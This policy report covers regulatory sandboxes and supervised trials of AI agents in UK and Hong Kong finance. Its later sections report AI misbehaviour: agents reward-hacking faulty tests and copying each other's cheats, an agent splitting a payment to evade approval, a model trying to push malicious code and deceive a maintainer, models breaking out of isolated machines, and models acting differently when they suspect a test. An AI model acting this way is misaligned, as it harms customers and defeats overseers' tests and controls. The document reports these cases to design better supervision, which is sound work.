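The FCA's older sandbox and its advice service attract a different group of firms from live testing. The FCA reports that 92% of the firms that engaged with them were doing so for the first time, and that 64% of the proposals had a retail element. The FCA could compare the AI problems in these applications with those in live testing to get some idea of what it misses when it selects well-prepared firms.

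Selective publication distorts the evidence further. Suppose 20 banks each test a filter that does nothing, and each test has a 5% chance of looking like a success by luck. There is a 64% chance that at least one bank will see an apparent success. If the other banks don't publish their results, readers will see no failures. A regulator can prevent this by reporting how every trial ended, including those that firms abandoned.

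### The case for confidentiality

Supervisors can reply that confidentiality makes firms more candid. A bank may hide its failures or stay out of the sandbox if it expects the press to report them. If the supervisor hears about them in private, it can still make the bank fix them. The requests in the UK for a safe harbour and for keeping live testing separate from supervision support this argument.

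But confidentiality also keeps useful information from other firms. A bank about to buy the same chatbot can't learn from a failure that only the first bank and its supervisor know about. In American aviation, pilots report mistakes in confidence to NASA, which removes identifying details and puts the reports in a public database. Respondents in the UK suggested that the FCA do something like this for AI by publishing anonymised performance ranges for similar uses.

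Anonymity is difficult in a cohort of five to ten firms whose names are public. If the FCA reported that a debt chatbot had failed, readers could probably guess whose it was. The FCA could make this harder by waiting until several firms had tested the same kind of tool, or by combining its results with those of regulators abroad. Neither would help if a tool was already harming customers. The FCA should then warn other firms immediately, even if they can guess the source.

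### Research on earlier fintech sandboxes

More than 50 countries have introduced regulatory sandboxes, and the best-known study of their effects is about how much money start-ups raise. *Regulatory Sandboxes and Fintech Funding* (Cornelli, Doerr and colleagues, 2024) examined firms that entered the FCA's original sandbox. It began as a Bank for International Settlements working paper, *Inside the regulatory sandbox* (2020). The FCA admitted firms at different dates, which helped the researchers separate the effect of entering from market-wide changes.

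After entering the sandbox, firms raised 15% more capital and their probability of raising any rose by 50%, according to the abstract of *Regulatory sandboxes and fintech funding*. A start-up with a 20% chance of finding investors in a given period, for example, would have a 30% chance after entry. Firms in the sandbox were also more likely to survive and filed more patents. The paper's evidence suggests that investors could judge these firms more easily and that the firms' regulatory costs fell.

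This is good evidence that the sandbox helped start-ups, one of the FCA's original aims, but it is little help in judging how their customers fared. A lender that charged struggling borrowers high fees could attract investors, survive for years and patent its software, and would count as a success on all of these measures. If investors treat admission as a sign of quality, the sandbox may help such a lender grow before anyone has measured how its borrowers fare.

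To study how customers fared, researchers would need to compare complaints, losses and compensation at sandbox firms with those at similar firms outside the sandbox. The Financial Ombudsman Service already records which firms people complain about, but a start-up with a few hundred customers could take years to generate enough complaints for a reliable comparison. Complaints would also leave out customers who never noticed the harm.

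## The first supervised trials of AI agents in finance

Most systems in the earlier trials produced text or scores that a person could check before anything happened. An AI agent can act before anyone checks, so if it pays the wrong company, the money may already be gone when someone notices. A trial therefore has to test what the agent may do and how well it decides, as well as what it writes. Supervisors in Hong Kong and the UK have admitted firms to test agents but have not published measurements of how well the agents perform.

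### Sandbox++

Hong Kong announced the first cohort of its GenA.I. Sandbox++ on 27 August 2026. According to the HKMA's *First cohort of GenA.I. Sandbox++*, the organisers received nearly 100 proposals and chose 36 use cases from 30 financial institutions, which are working with 27 technology partners. This is the first cohort to focus on agents, although at least 17 of the 27 use cases in the HKMA's previous cohort had explored them.

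Four regulators run the programme: the HKMA, the Securities and Futures Commission (SFC), the Insurance Authority and the Mandatory Provident Fund Schemes Authority (MPFA), which oversees compulsory pension savings. Of the 30 institutions, 12 are banks and the rest are insurers, investment firms, pension trustees and three payment companies. A joint sandbox suits agents because one request can involve products overseen by different regulators. A customer who asks an agent to manage their savings could end up with a bank deposit, a fund and an insurance policy, and a regulator that looked at only one of these might miss that the combination was unsuitable.

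The MPFA's *List of selected participants for the first cohort of the GenA.I. Sandbox++* (2026) gives 12 examples of the firms' proposals. Eight are for managing risk or fighting fraud, such as a tool that detects altered medical documents. Only two, agentic payment and a multi-agent system for wealth management, clearly concern a customer's own money. The balance may differ across the full set of 36.

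The HKMA also wants the cohort to examine how AI can supervise the actions of other AI systems. Timing matters more for payments than for text, because a bank can correct a chatbot's mistake in the next message, but a transfer through Hong Kong's Faster Payment System arrives within seconds and the recipient may refuse to return it. The supervising model must therefore check each payment before it is sent and be able to block it. It must also have access to the customer's original request, because a payment of HK$3,000 to a travel agency looks normal on its own but is wrong if the customer had asked the agent to get a refund from that agency.

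The organisers ranked the proposals by innovation, technical complexity and potential value to the industry. They also took advice from four academics in financial technology, information systems and computing. As in the first cohort of the original sandbox, the published criteria do not include possible harm to customers, an omission that matters more when a product can spend a customer's money.

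Participants were due to join a platform at Cyberport's supercomputing centre and begin technical trials later in 2026. No results have been published yet, so the only public evidence is the plans.

### How HKT's Agentic ID would work

HKT Payment, the financial services arm of a Hong Kong telecommunications company, will test a way to register and verify AI agents that start payments. According to its press release, which LiveNews.co.nz (2026) republished under the headline *HKT to participate in GenA.I. Sandbox++*, the company designed the trial to address a gap in existing identity checks. Financial firms know how to verify people and businesses, but their procedures don't cover agents or settle who is ultimately responsible for what an agent does.

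HKT's proposed solution, "Agentic ID", ties each agent to a verified person or company using two existing technologies, decentralised identifiers and verifiable credentials. A decentralised identifier is a digital name whose owner can prove control of it with a cryptographic key, without relying on a central register. A verifiable credential is a digitally signed statement, such as "we have checked this customer's identity".

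HKT's announcement names these parts but does not set out the full sequence. A payment in a system of this kind could work as follows, with invented limits:

1. Ms Wong proves her identity to HKT and decides what her agent may do. She lets it buy groceries and pay household bills, up to HK$1,000 at a time and HK$5,000 a month.
2. The agent receives its own identifier and a pair of keys, one private and one public. HKT signs a credential that links the agent's identifier to Ms Wong and records her limits.
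3. The agent fills an online basket with groceries worth HK$640. It writes a payment order, signs it with its private key and sends it with the credential.
4. The payment provider checks both signatures. It confirms that Ms Wong has not cancelled the credential and that the order is within her limits.
5. The provider pays the shop or refuses. In either case it records which agent gave the order, for whom and under what authority.

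The signatures make an order very hard to forge. Anyone can check a signature with the public key, but making one requires the private key. Changing HK$640 to HK$6,400 in an order would invalidate its signature. HKT also plans to use zero-knowledge proofs, which let someone prove a statement without revealing the information behind it. The agent could prove to a wine shop that Ms Wong is over 18 without disclosing her date of birth.

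### What a valid credential proves

If all these checks succeed, the provider has good evidence that the order came from an agent Ms Wong had authorised, but no evidence that the agent chose well.

| What goes wrong | Would the checks stop the payment? |
|---|---|
| A stranger's agent pretends to be Ms Wong's | Yes |
| The agent tries to spend more than she allowed | Yes, if the credential includes limits |
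| She cancelled the agent's authority an hour ago | Yes, if the provider's records are up to date |
| A thief has copied the agent's private key | No, until someone cancels the credential |
| The agent orders ten bags of rice instead of one | No, if the total is within her limits |
| Hidden text on a website persuades the agent to buy from a fake shop | No, unless she has restricted it to approved shops |

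The fake shop is the most worrying case, because the agent is genuine and the customer has authorised it. A criminal can mislead the agent without stealing its identity, so better cryptography would not help.

Spending limits cap the loss from bad purchases but don't prevent them. Ms Wong's agent can waste at most HK$5,000 a month. If its only limit were HK$1,000 per payment, it could spend HK$20,000 in an afternoon by making 20 payments. HKT does not mention spending limits in its announcement, although they may be the most useful thing a credential could contain for customers.

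Small mistakes also add up. Suppose 100,000 customers each have an agent that makes 40 payments a month, and 1% of the payments are for the wrong thing. The agents would make 40,000 bad purchases a month, and a provider that counted only unauthorised payments would miss all of them.

A signed record could even weaken a customer's position in a dispute. Payment rules often protect people better against payments they did not authorise than against purchases they regret, and the credential shows that Ms Wong authorised her agent. At Hong Kong Fintech Week in November, Financial Secretary Paul Chan said that institutions that deploy AI must answer for what it does (Now Finance, 2026). Discussing banks' internal controls in The Standard's *Banks need take accountability in using AI says HKMA* (2026), the HKMA's head of enforcement says he will not accept the excuse that the machine caused the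 problem.

This principle is easy to apply when a bank supplies the agent, but harder when Ms Wong brings an agent from a technology company and HKT only carries out the agent's orders. HKT could then say that it checked everything it could, while the technology company might not answer to any financial regulator.

To show that Agentic ID works, HKT would need to report how many forged, expired and cancelled credentials the system accepted, and how many valid ones it refused. Testing the agent's judgement would take a separate trial. Testers could give the agent several hundred shopping tasks with known good answers, put misleading text on some of the websites, and count how often it bought what the customer wanted.

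### The HKMA's framework and its paper on agents

In autumn 2026 the HKMA published two documents on how banks should govern AI. The first, the ART (accountability, resilience and trust) framework, was published on 15 October and covers banks' use of AI in general. 卢 reports that Arthur Yuen, the HKMA's deputy chief executive, said the framework would give banks a clear foundation for developing and deploying AI responsibly, with clear responsibilities, resilient operations and effective human oversight.

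The second is the *Discussion Paper on Agentic A.I. Governance in the Banking Sector*. In October the HKMA described it as forthcoming, and by 2 November had published it and invited comments, according to EconoTimes' *Hong Kong Launches Project SAGE to Study AI Agents in Finance* (2026). The paper contains preliminary views and creates no new obligations, but it is a good guide to what the HKMA may ask for later.

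According to one respondent's summary, the HKMA's main proposals are that banks tell customers about their use of agents, offer human help and review, keep meaningful human oversight, and make it possible to trace what an agent did. In its October release, the HKMA also raised a registry of material AI agents as a topic for discussion, but it has not required one. A registry would be most useful if it listed what each agent can access, how much it can spend and who can stop it. If a supplier then reported a serious fault, the bank would know within minutes which accounts were at risk.

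The summary comes from Kerry Thornhill, a master's student at the University of North Texas, who sent the HKMA a response about customers' ability to challenge an agent's decision. The main example in Contestability's *Making agentic banking decisions contestable* is a fictional loan applicant called Mei Lau. She earns HK$24,000 a month in salary and HK$6,000 from a regular services contract, and the loan requires an income of HK$30,000.

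In one version, the bank's agent mistakes the contract payments for transfers between her own accounts and refuses the loan. The refusal lists the excluded payments, so she can explain what they are, and a human reviewer corrects the mistake. In the other version, the agent correctly applies a bank rule against counting income from contracts that can end with less than 90 days' notice, and hers can end with 30. She wants to know why this makes the whole payment count as zero. Rechecking the calculation won't answer her, and the reviewer doesn't know the reason for the rule.

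Thornhill has not tried the proposal at a bank, but the example shows a weakness in trials that measure only accuracy, because a tester would count the second refusal as correct. If the rule is unreasonable, an agent that applies it perfectly will harm more people than a loan officer who sometimes makes exceptions. A trial should therefore record how many customers object, what they object to and whether their objections reach anyone with the authority to change the rule.

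### Smaller banks

Lai reported that the industry welcomed the HKMA's latest paper, but that smaller banks could struggle with model governance. Much of the cost of governing agents does not depend on a bank's size. If every bank needs three specialists to approve and monitor its agents, a large bank might spread their salaries over 60 agents and a small one over only four. The small bank may then rely on assurances from its supplier, which wants to keep selling the product.

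Supervisors could reduce this cost by sharing testing methods. The HKMA is developing a toolkit with the Bank for International Settlements' Innovation Hub, the FCA and the Saudi central bank to help banks and regulators judge whether a particular use of AI is reliable. It planned to test a prototype in the last quarter of 2026 and release the toolkit early in 2027, according to the Hong Kong China News Agency (2026). A small bank could use the toolkit to check a supplier's claims if the toolkit included realistic tasks and not just a list of questions to ask. The news agency also reported that the SFC was considering further guidance on how its existing principles apply to agents.

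### Project SAGE

The HKMA launched Project SAGE (Securing Agentic Finance with Governance and Enablement) on 2 November 2026. Unlike Sandbox++, in which firms test particular products, SAGE is a study of what agents might do in finance and what controls they would need. *Know your agent* (Cheng, 2026) describes it as a response to the governance and security risks of agents that conduct transactions.

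The HKMA plans to study three settings: personal shopping and payments, companies' purchasing and treasury work, and payments between machines. It will look at how to verify an agent's identity and authority, how to connect different providers' systems, and what legal framework agents need. EconoTimes notes that these are research subjects and that the HKMA has not announced any of them as live services.

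Consumer and corporate agents need different controls. Ms Wong can review her agent's purchases at the end of the month. A company's treasury agent might move HK$50 million overnight, so the company needs rules for approving transfers before they happen. Companies already have such rules for their staff, and often require two people to approve a large payment. Two agents built on the same model would be a poor substitute for those two people, since both agents could make the same mistake.

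HKT's trial addresses SAGE's question about identity, but it could also lead to incompatible systems. Octopus Cards and WeChat Pay are in the same cohort. If each company developed its own agent identity system, Ms Wong would need separate credentials for each wallet and might forget to cancel one. A common standard would let her see and cancel them all in one place.

An expert group supports the project, with members from financial institutions, technology providers, professional services firms and universities, according to 第一财经's *香港金管局推出SAGE项目及成立代理式金融专家小组* (2026). The announcement also mentions other stakeholders, but not consumer groups. The HKMA would benefit from including consumer groups, because people who advise customers after a disputed payment know which records those customers usually lack.

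### How autonomous agents are in UK finance

The Bank of England and the FCA regularly survey UK financial firms about AI. The Bank of England's *Artificial intelligence in UK financial services* (2026) reports the fourth and most recent survey. The third, in 2024, serves as a baseline because it predates most firms' first trials of agents. It found that 55% of AI uses involved some automated decision-making, but only 2% made decisions fully autonomously.

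By December 2025 British banks were ahead of their European rivals in trials of customer-facing agents, according to The Star's *Agentic AI race by British banks raises new risks for regulator* (2025). Gartner, a research firm that sells technology advice, predicted that 40% of financial services firms would use agents by the end of 2026. It also expected companies across all industries to cancel more than 40% of their agent projects by the end of 2027 because of rising costs and unclear value.

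*FCA sets out expectations for agentic AI in financial services* (Albu, 2026) reports that the FCA now sees firms moving from experiments with agents to deployment. This is a supervisor's impression of the market, and it doesn't measure how autonomous the agents are. An agent that prepares a payment for a person to approve and one that sends the money by itself would both count as deployed. A survey could distinguish the two with questions about how many payments a firm's agents made without approval and how large the largest one was.

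### The agentic payments trial

The second cohort of the FCA's AI Live Testing includes agentic payments, but the FCA has not said which firm is testing them or what the agent is allowed to buy.

A live test can show how people use their control over an agent. In the example of Ms Wong, the customer chose sensible limits, but many real customers will probably accept whatever limit the app suggests. A default of £500 a month instead of £5,000 could therefore protect them more than a clearer warning would. The firm could offer different defaults to randomly chosen groups, then compare how much money went on unwanted purchases and how often people had to raise the limit.

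The firm should also ask customers about a random sample of payments, because the people most attracted to an agent that handles everything may never look at their statements.

Sarah Breeden, the Bank of England's deputy governor for financial stability, names consent among the biggest issues with agentic payments, along with disputes and liability for mistakes. Pinsent Masons reports that she is particularly concerned about consent to multiple transactions. If customers have to approve every payment, the agent saves them little time and they may start approving without reading, but if they approve everything in advance, they may authorise purchases they never imagined. A reasonable compromise is to let the agent make small, familiar payments alone but ask about new payees and unusual amounts. The live test could show how many requests people consider carefully before they start approving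 them automatically.

### The Mills Review

The FCA launched the Mills Review of AI in retail finance in January 2026 and published it in July. Its main message, according to Lewis Silkin (2026), is that AI is changing from a back-office tool into a more autonomous part of how firms deliver regulated services. The FCA's *Review into the long-term impact of AI on retail financial services* says Sheldon Mills set out to explore a range of plausible futures, so the review contains recommendations and scenarios rather than trial results.

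In one scenario, agents could switch people's insurance and carry out other transactions for them by 2030. Only 30% of UK adults have life insurance or income protection, and the FCA sees a benefit in agents that know a customer's circumstances and could point out a gap in their cover. But Insurance News' *AI agents to be 'powerful gatekeepers'* reports that agents could also influence which products people see and how they compare them.

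A customer can't easily tell whether an AI agent is steering them toward products that pay its supplier more. Suppose one insurer pays the supplier £80 for each sale and another pays £20. The agent may recommend the first insurer's policy simply because it is better. A supervised trial could check this by giving the agent the same customers and policies twice, with the payments swapped the second time. If the recommendations changed, the payments would be influencing them. This test needs no real customers, so a firm could run it long before launch.

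The review also calls for two kinds of digital identity, one for the person who delegates authority and one for the agent. According to Addleshaw Goddard, customers should be able to give an agent authority that is limited, verifiable and easy to withdraw. HKT is trying to build something similar. The UK does not yet define agent identity, and companies have begun to set their own standards for particular uses. The review warns that incompatible standards could lead to poor outcomes for consumers.

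In October the FCA took up several of these points. It plans a framework for agentic finance that covers identity, delegated authority, accountability and how agents carry out transactions, according to PYMNTS's *UK’s FCA Plans Regulatory Framework for Agentic Finance* (2026).

### The FCA's guidance on agents

The FCA published its guidance on agentic AI on 24 November 2026. It addresses technology companies and social media platforms as well as regulated firms, because any of them might offer an agent that handles people's money.

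The first issue is authorisation. Whether a company needs permission from the FCA depends on what its agent does, even if the company calls itself a technology provider. Albu lists payment services, credit broking and financial advice among the activities that may require authorisation. An agent can also move into regulated activity after launch. It might begin by explaining how savings accounts differ, then remember a user's income and debts, and end up recommending a particular account. According to Freeths' *FCA's Mills Review*, the Mills Review had also raised the question of when AI services begin to resemble regulated advice.

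This is difficult to settle with a single test, because the same software may give one user general information and another something close to personal advice. A company could have a specialist review a sample of real conversations each month to judge whether any had crossed into personal advice. The FCA says it will keep assessing agents' services, including how they change.

The guidance on payments concerns agents that customers bring to a firm. The firm should work out how to recognise an agent, what the customer has consented to, what the agent may do, and how the customer can get help if something goes wrong. It should also consider whether to accept an agent's payment instructions, and what liability it would take on by doing so. The FCA has not told firms to accept or refuse these instructions. Refusing every agent would be simple, but some customers might then give their agent their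 password, and the firm could not then tell the agent from the customer.

The guidance also refers to the Consumer Duty. Agents complicate the Duty because the agent, rather than the customer, may read a firm's information. For example, a saver might have £10,000 in a fixed deposit at 4% with 90 days left when their agent finds an account that pays 4.5%. Moving the money would earn about £12 more over those 90 days, but a penalty of 60 days' interest would cost about £66, leaving the saver more than £50 worse off.

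The agent has a valid credential and has received a clear explanation of the penalty. A bank that just followed the instruction might still allow foreseeable harm. It could instead send the saver a short message with the two figures and wait for an answer. This wouldn't be practical for every transaction, but it is an easy way to prevent an obvious loss. A live test could measure how often savers changed their minds after seeing the message.

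The FCA also expects AI providers to attach clear disclaimers to financial information and advice, and to back them with operational safeguards. The safeguards are essential because a disclaimer written for people does nothing if only an agent reads it. O’Hanlon (2026) reports in *FCA says consumer control is vital for agentic AI* that the regulator wants clear limits on agents to protect consumers.

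UK Finance, the banking trade body, had argued that regulators should not introduce guidance prematurely and should concentrate on points of genuine uncertainty (UK Finance, 2025). Which activities require authorisation seems to be one such point, since a start-up needs to know whether it must have a licence before it builds a product. The FCA has left other matters open and plans an Agentic Policy Sprint with firms, policymakers and technology companies.

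Shortly before the guidance, the FCA issued a joint statement on personal AI agents with the Competition and Markets Authority, the Information Commissioner's Office and the communications regulator Ofcom. The four work together in the UK's Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). The DRCF's earlier paper, *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026), described agents as a shift from AI as a tool to AI that acts on behalf of its users. An agent that switches someone's insurance may read their medical history, favour a partner company and make a payment within a few seconds. Those actions raise questions of privacy, competition and financial regulation, so a trial supervised by the FCA alone could miss problems that the other regulators would recognise.

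## Whether the sandbox model works for more capable agents

An agent that pays bills is in some ways easier to test than a chatbot. Each payment has an amount, a recipient and a time, so a tester can count errors instead of judging the quality of a paragraph. A bank can also enforce limits in ordinary software outside the model, so the limits hold even if a website misleads the agent.

The usual features of a supervised sandbox suit such an agent well. The firm can start with a few customers and small sums, and a spending limit caps what each customer can lose. It can use logs to trace a bad payment to the step that went wrong and find everyone else affected by the same fault. A named person can stop the agent within minutes, and a supervisor who sees the agent early can ask for a missing control before thousands of people depend on it. The FCA already expects firms to have much of the knowledge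 such a trial would produce. According to Albu, the FCA's November guidance requests that regulated firms show they understand how much autonomy their systems have and which controls they need, in real time and under stress.

Refusing to test agents also has drawbacks. The Mills Review argues that agents acting within agreed limits could help people who rarely switch to better products or who go without advice, according to PYMNTS's *FCA Seeks More AI Regulation as Agents Take Over Finance* (2026). If supervised firms can't offer such agents, customers may get them from companies no financial supervisor has examined.

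The case for the sandbox model is strongest for an agent with one job and a fixed limit, such as paying household bills. It gets weaker as agents take on longer tasks, work alongside other agents and use the open internet.

### Long tasks

Suppose Ms Wong, the Hong Kong customer whose agent buys her groceries, asks it to find cheaper home insurance. It has to read her current policy, collect quotes, fill in forms, compare exclusions, buy the new policy and cancel the old one, which might take 50 steps. If the agent gets each step right 99% of the time, errors are independent and nothing corrects them, its chance of finishing without an error is:

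0.99^50 ≈ 0.605

The agent therefore completes only about 60% of such tasks without an error. The table shows how quickly this rate changes with the length of the task and the reliability of each step.

| Reliability per step | 10 steps | 50 steps | 200 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 90.4% | 60.5% | 13.4% |
| 99.9% | 99.0% | 95.1% | 81.9% |
| 99.99% | 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% |

A firm that tested the 99% agent only on 10-step tasks would see it finish nine out of ten tasks without error, and could easily think it was almost ready for longer ones.

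Both assumptions may make the agent look worse than it is. If half of all tasks are easy and cause no errors, while the other half have a 2% error rate per step, the average is still 1%, but the agent finishes 68% of 50-step tasks without an error. Agents also notice some of their own mistakes. If the agent corrects four out of five, its success rate rises to about 90%.

Some mistakes can't be corrected, though. An agent can rewrite a form many times before sending it, but if it cancels the old policy a week before the new one starts, Ms Wong has no cover for that week. Each step may be correct on its own, so testing the steps separately would miss the fault. The firm should test whole tasks and put its strictest checks just before the steps that are hard to undo.

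Whole tasks take many steps to test, so a test limited to 500 steps can cover 500 single-step questions but only ten tasks of 50 steps each. Even if the agent completes all ten without a failure, its true failure rate could be as high as 26% with 95% confidence, by the same calculation that gives the rule of three.

### Agents that copy each other

Firms usually test an agent alone, but many agents will read other agents' work. *Causal Evidence for the Emergence and Spread of Reward Hacking* (Vaid, 2026) reports 17 experiments, with about 20,000 agents, on what happens when they do.

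Each agent received a programming problem with a faulty automatic test, which correct code would fail. The instructions told it not to get around the tests, and to stop and explain if it couldn't do the task as specified. An honest agent therefore failed the test or reported the problem, while an agent that cheated could pass. In many of the experiments, agents could also read a shared record of their teammates' code, often with a label showing whether the system had accepted it. These are some of the results for one OpenAI model:

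| What the agent saw | Share that cheated |
|---|---|
| No teammates' work | 7% |
| Only honest work by teammates | 4% |
| A teammate's cheat, labelled as accepted | 94% |
| An accepted cheat, with a note that an audit had reversed the acceptance | 68% |
| A teammate's cheat after an AI reviewer had judged it | 34% |

The last row should worry banks that plan to use one model to check another. The reviewer approved only 1 of 172 cheats, but the rejected code stayed in the record, and 59 of the 172 agents that saw it cheated. Vaid suggests that an "accepted" label acts as permission, and that the record shows agents a method that works.

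Something similar could happen with payments. Suppose a company's treasury agents share a log, and any payment above HK$1 million needs a person's approval. One agent splits a HK$1.8 million payment into two payments of HK$900,000, and the payment system accepts both. The other agents can now read in the log that splitting works, although each might have asked for approval when tested alone.

It is unclear whether agents would do this in practice, because all of Vaid's tasks were programming problems and most of the experiments started with a planted cheat. The effect also varied. Anthropic's Claude Opus 5.5 reported the faulty test in all 84 cases where it could see an accepted cheat. In networks of 256 agents, cheating rose from 11% to 30% over three rounds on one problem, but on a second problem all 3,055 agents followed the rule.

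Some agents cheated without a planted example. When Vaid told lone agents that the system would accept code that passed the visible tests, 30 of 68 cheated. Without that sentence, 4 of 68 agents with an empty record did. A bank could easily include a similar sentence in its agents' instructions, such as "The system will release any payment that passes the automatic checks."

### Realism and containment

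A realistic trial of a shopping agent has to give it internet access, because the fake shops it could encounter are online. But with that access, the agent can affect people who never agreed to take part in the trial.

The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, encountered this problem in July 2026. In a cybersecurity test, models acted against real people who had no part in it (AISI, 2026). In the most serious case, Anthropic's Mythos 5 tried to get malicious code into a real software project and to deceive its maintainer. A human reviewer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm.

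AISI had deliberately allowed internet access and switched off the developers' cyber safeguards to measure what the models could do, so the model had not escaped from anything. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that it had accepted this risk with earlier models and did not reconsider quickly enough as models improved. Agents acted outside their task in 10 of the 122 runs. Nine of those were among Mythos 5's 43 runs, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026).

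Two details matter for financial trials. Some of the instructions contained a mistake that led the agent to believe it could not succeed within the rules. A shopping agent will face the same situation whenever a customer asks for a price that no honest shop offers. Testers should include such requests, away from real shops, and check that the agent reports failure. One agent also left public messages offering to work with other agents on the same challenge, and later agents found and used what it had left behind. Tests that influence each other are not independent, so a long run of clean results is weaker evidence than the rule of three suggests.

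A test can also reach the internet by accident. In September, Anthropic described four incidents in tests that should have been offline but were connected because of a configuration error. The same outside partner had built the tests in all four incidents, which is a reason for supervisors not to rely on a single testing company.

OpenAI moved towards stricter isolation. *OpenAI says it's cutting off internet access for frontier model training* (Campbell, 2026) reported in October that the company would no longer let frontier models use the internet during training. OpenAI then had its strongest models attack the new barriers. The models found ways out of hardened virtual machines, new routes to the internet and ways to communicate between isolated tasks, according to OpenAI's *Securing our frontier model training environment*. In November, EconoTimes' *OpenAI tightens model safeguards after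 security incident* reported that the lesson of an earlier incident was that isolated computers alone can't contain highly capable models. OpenAI now also monitors most uses of its models.

Such precautions take extra computing and time. eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* puts the extra computing at 20% during development. AISI paused its riskiest cyber tests after the incident and could not resume most of its work until around the start of October, according to its *Building a more secure environment for evaluating dangerous capabilities* (2026).

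A financial supervisor can't simply copy OpenAI, because a trial without real shops or customers can't show how either will respond to an agent. The supervisor could require firms to test agents first on an offline copy of the web that includes fake shops, then allow live purchases from approved shops. The payment provider would block purchases from any other shop, even if the agent tried to get around the restriction. A spending limit alone isn't enough, since an agent can also do harm by sending messages or giving away private data.

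### When a model suspects a test

Recent frontier models often suspect that someone is testing them, and a model that behaves well for this reason may behave worse in ordinary use. Suppose an agent does 100 trial tasks and suspects a test in 80 of them. It behaves well in all 80 but misuses money in 2 of the other 20. The failure rate in the trial is 2%, but it could be 10% in ordinary use if the agent never suspects a test there.

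Models' ability to recognise tests has already limited AISI's research. In *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's Behaviour*, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026) recreated the July incident in a simulation to see how several models would act. They left OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra out of that analysis because it recognised the simulation too often for them to trust the result. Newer Claude models behaved better than Mythos 5, but AISI and Anthropic disagree about whether the reason is better training or awareness of the test, according to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026).

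Live testing partly solves this, because a trial with real customers and real shops looks the same to the agent as ordinary use. But a model can also mistake real use for a test. Mythos 5 often concluded, on poor grounds, that real people were part of the simulation. A payment agent that did this could treat a customer's savings as simulated money.

Testers need to watch what an agent does, because its answers about an action may not predict whether it will take it. Järviniemi and colleagues stopped models in the middle of the task and asked them about the attack. The models consistently answered that the attack would cause harm, but six of the seven frequently went ahead with it when the task resumed. A bank's agent could likewise answer every question about the payment rules correctly and still break them when a task becomes difficult.

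### When the supplier changes the model

An update can make any of these results out of date. Vaid compared three OpenAI models before and after they saw one cheat accepted. The cheating rate rose from 9% to 86% for GPT-4.1, from 17% to 58% for GPT-5.6 Terra and from 44% to 96% for GPT-5.6 Luna. A firm that switched between these models would have a noticeably different agent, even with the same instructions and supplier.

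A newer model can also behave better than its predecessor. In AISI's simulation, Claude Opus 5 often continued the attack, but Opus 5.5 did not. A supervisor that relied on the older result would be too strict with the newer model. Good behaviour in one setting also doesn't guarantee good behaviour in another. Vaid cites a different 2026 study in which an earlier Claude model copied its teammates' cheats far more often than an OpenAI model did.

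An agent can change even if the model stays the same, for example when a firm gives it a new tool or lets it remember earlier conversations. Each test result should therefore list the agent's tools, memory, permissions and model version.

### Agents outside the sandbox

Supervised sandboxes are voluntary, so a company can let its agent spend customers' money without joining one. OpenAI launched its personal agents, called Dots, in September 2026 to schedule meetings, arrange travel and handle other tasks, according to CBS News' *Sam Altman unveils "dots," OpenAI's new AI personal agent*. In November it added a digital wallet. Steele (2026), in *OpenAI rolls out ChatGPT Wallet to let Dots AI agents make purchases*, explains that the wallet gives the agent a payment token instead of the customer's card details.

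For now, the wallet is only available to subscribers to an expensive plan in the United States. They see the items and the total, choose a card and approve each purchase with a security check such as a fingerprint. This keeps a human in the loop and should prevent many unwanted purchases, as long as people read what they approve. But OpenAI expects customers to delegate more over time, so human approval, the most important protection, may gradually disappear.

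In the UK, such a company might still need the FCA's permission, and Albu reports that the FCA is prepared to use its powers against firms that offer regulated services without it. But Parliament decides which services need permission. According to PYMNTS, Sheldon Mills told the Financial Times that the FCA would need greater authority to keep up, and asked the government to examine whether its rules should cover the use of models such as ChatGPT and Claude.

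Financial rules would go too far if they required the maker of a general-purpose model to get a licence because people sometimes ask it about mortgages. Setting conditions at the point of payment would be more practical. Banks and card companies are already supervised, and they could set low payment limits for any agent that had not passed an approved test. But this would give them power over which agents succeed, and some of them will sell their own agents.

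### Retesting after updates

When a model changes, the simplest remedy is to repeat the test. In July, OpenAI replayed situations in which a model had misbehaved during internal use, this time with new safeguards. The safeguards caught considerably more of the misaligned actions, and OpenAI rated the ones they missed as low severity. A bank could similarly save the situations in which its agent failed and replay them after every update.

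The time a bank spends on retesting depends on how often the supplier changes the model. Standard Chartered's first test in Singapore took about 600 hours. If a repeat took a tenth of that and the model changed every month, the bank would spend 720 hours a year retesting one agent.

A stronger objection is that retesting delays improvements. If an update fixes a weakness that criminals are using, every day of testing leaves customers exposed. A firm could run a short test immediately, install the update with lower spending limits, and restore the old limits after the full test. It should also keep writing new test cases, because replaying old ones can only find failures that someone has already seen.

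### Small limits, raised in stages

A firm can learn from real payments without risking much money. If 200 customers each let an agent spend up to £50 a month, their combined losses can't exceed £10,000 a month. If each agent made 40 payments a month, the firm would have 8,000 payments, enough to measure common errors. It could then raise the limits if the results were good and lower them if the results got worse.

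The main drawback is that customers have to wait to use the agent for the larger tasks where it might save them the most. Each stage also needs staff to check a sample of payments.

When a firm raises an agent's spending limit in stages, safety at £50 is only weak evidence of safety at £5,000. Criminals have little reason to attack an agent that can spend only £50, so there may be few attacks in the early stages. Larger purchases also involve different decisions, such as whether to accept a contract that is hard to cancel. Before each increase, the firm should therefore have specialists attack a copy of the agent that has the higher limit and uses test money. If these attacks missed a flaw, the staged limits would still reduce the number of people who lost money.

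### Reporting incidents

Financial firms could report serious agent failures to their supervisor, which would then warn other firms. The reports should include near misses. The July test caused no harm that AISI could find, so a scheme that covered only losses would have missed one of the most informative incidents of the year. AISI published its account a week after discovering the problem.

Finding incidents can require reviewing millions of transcripts. To check for others like the four it already knew about, Anthropic scanned old transcripts with software, then had Claude review the 9.2 million that the software flagged. The review found the same four incidents and no others as serious. A bank could search its agents' logs in the same way, but the logs contain details of people's purchases, so the bank would need strict rules about who could read them.

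Reporting can also make thorough firms look more dangerous, because a bank that searches every log will report more incidents than one that waits for complaints. Supervisors could reduce this problem by asking how each firm looked for incidents and how many payments its agents made, and by checking a random sample of logs at firms that report nothing.

### Trials with many agents

A supervisor has to test agents together to find out whether bad behaviour spreads between them. A single bank can do this with copies of its own agent, but it can't easily include its competitors' agents. Hong Kong's Sandbox++ would suit a joint trial because its 30 institutions share a platform. They could connect their agents to a simulated market, add one agent that breaks a rule, and count how many others break it too.

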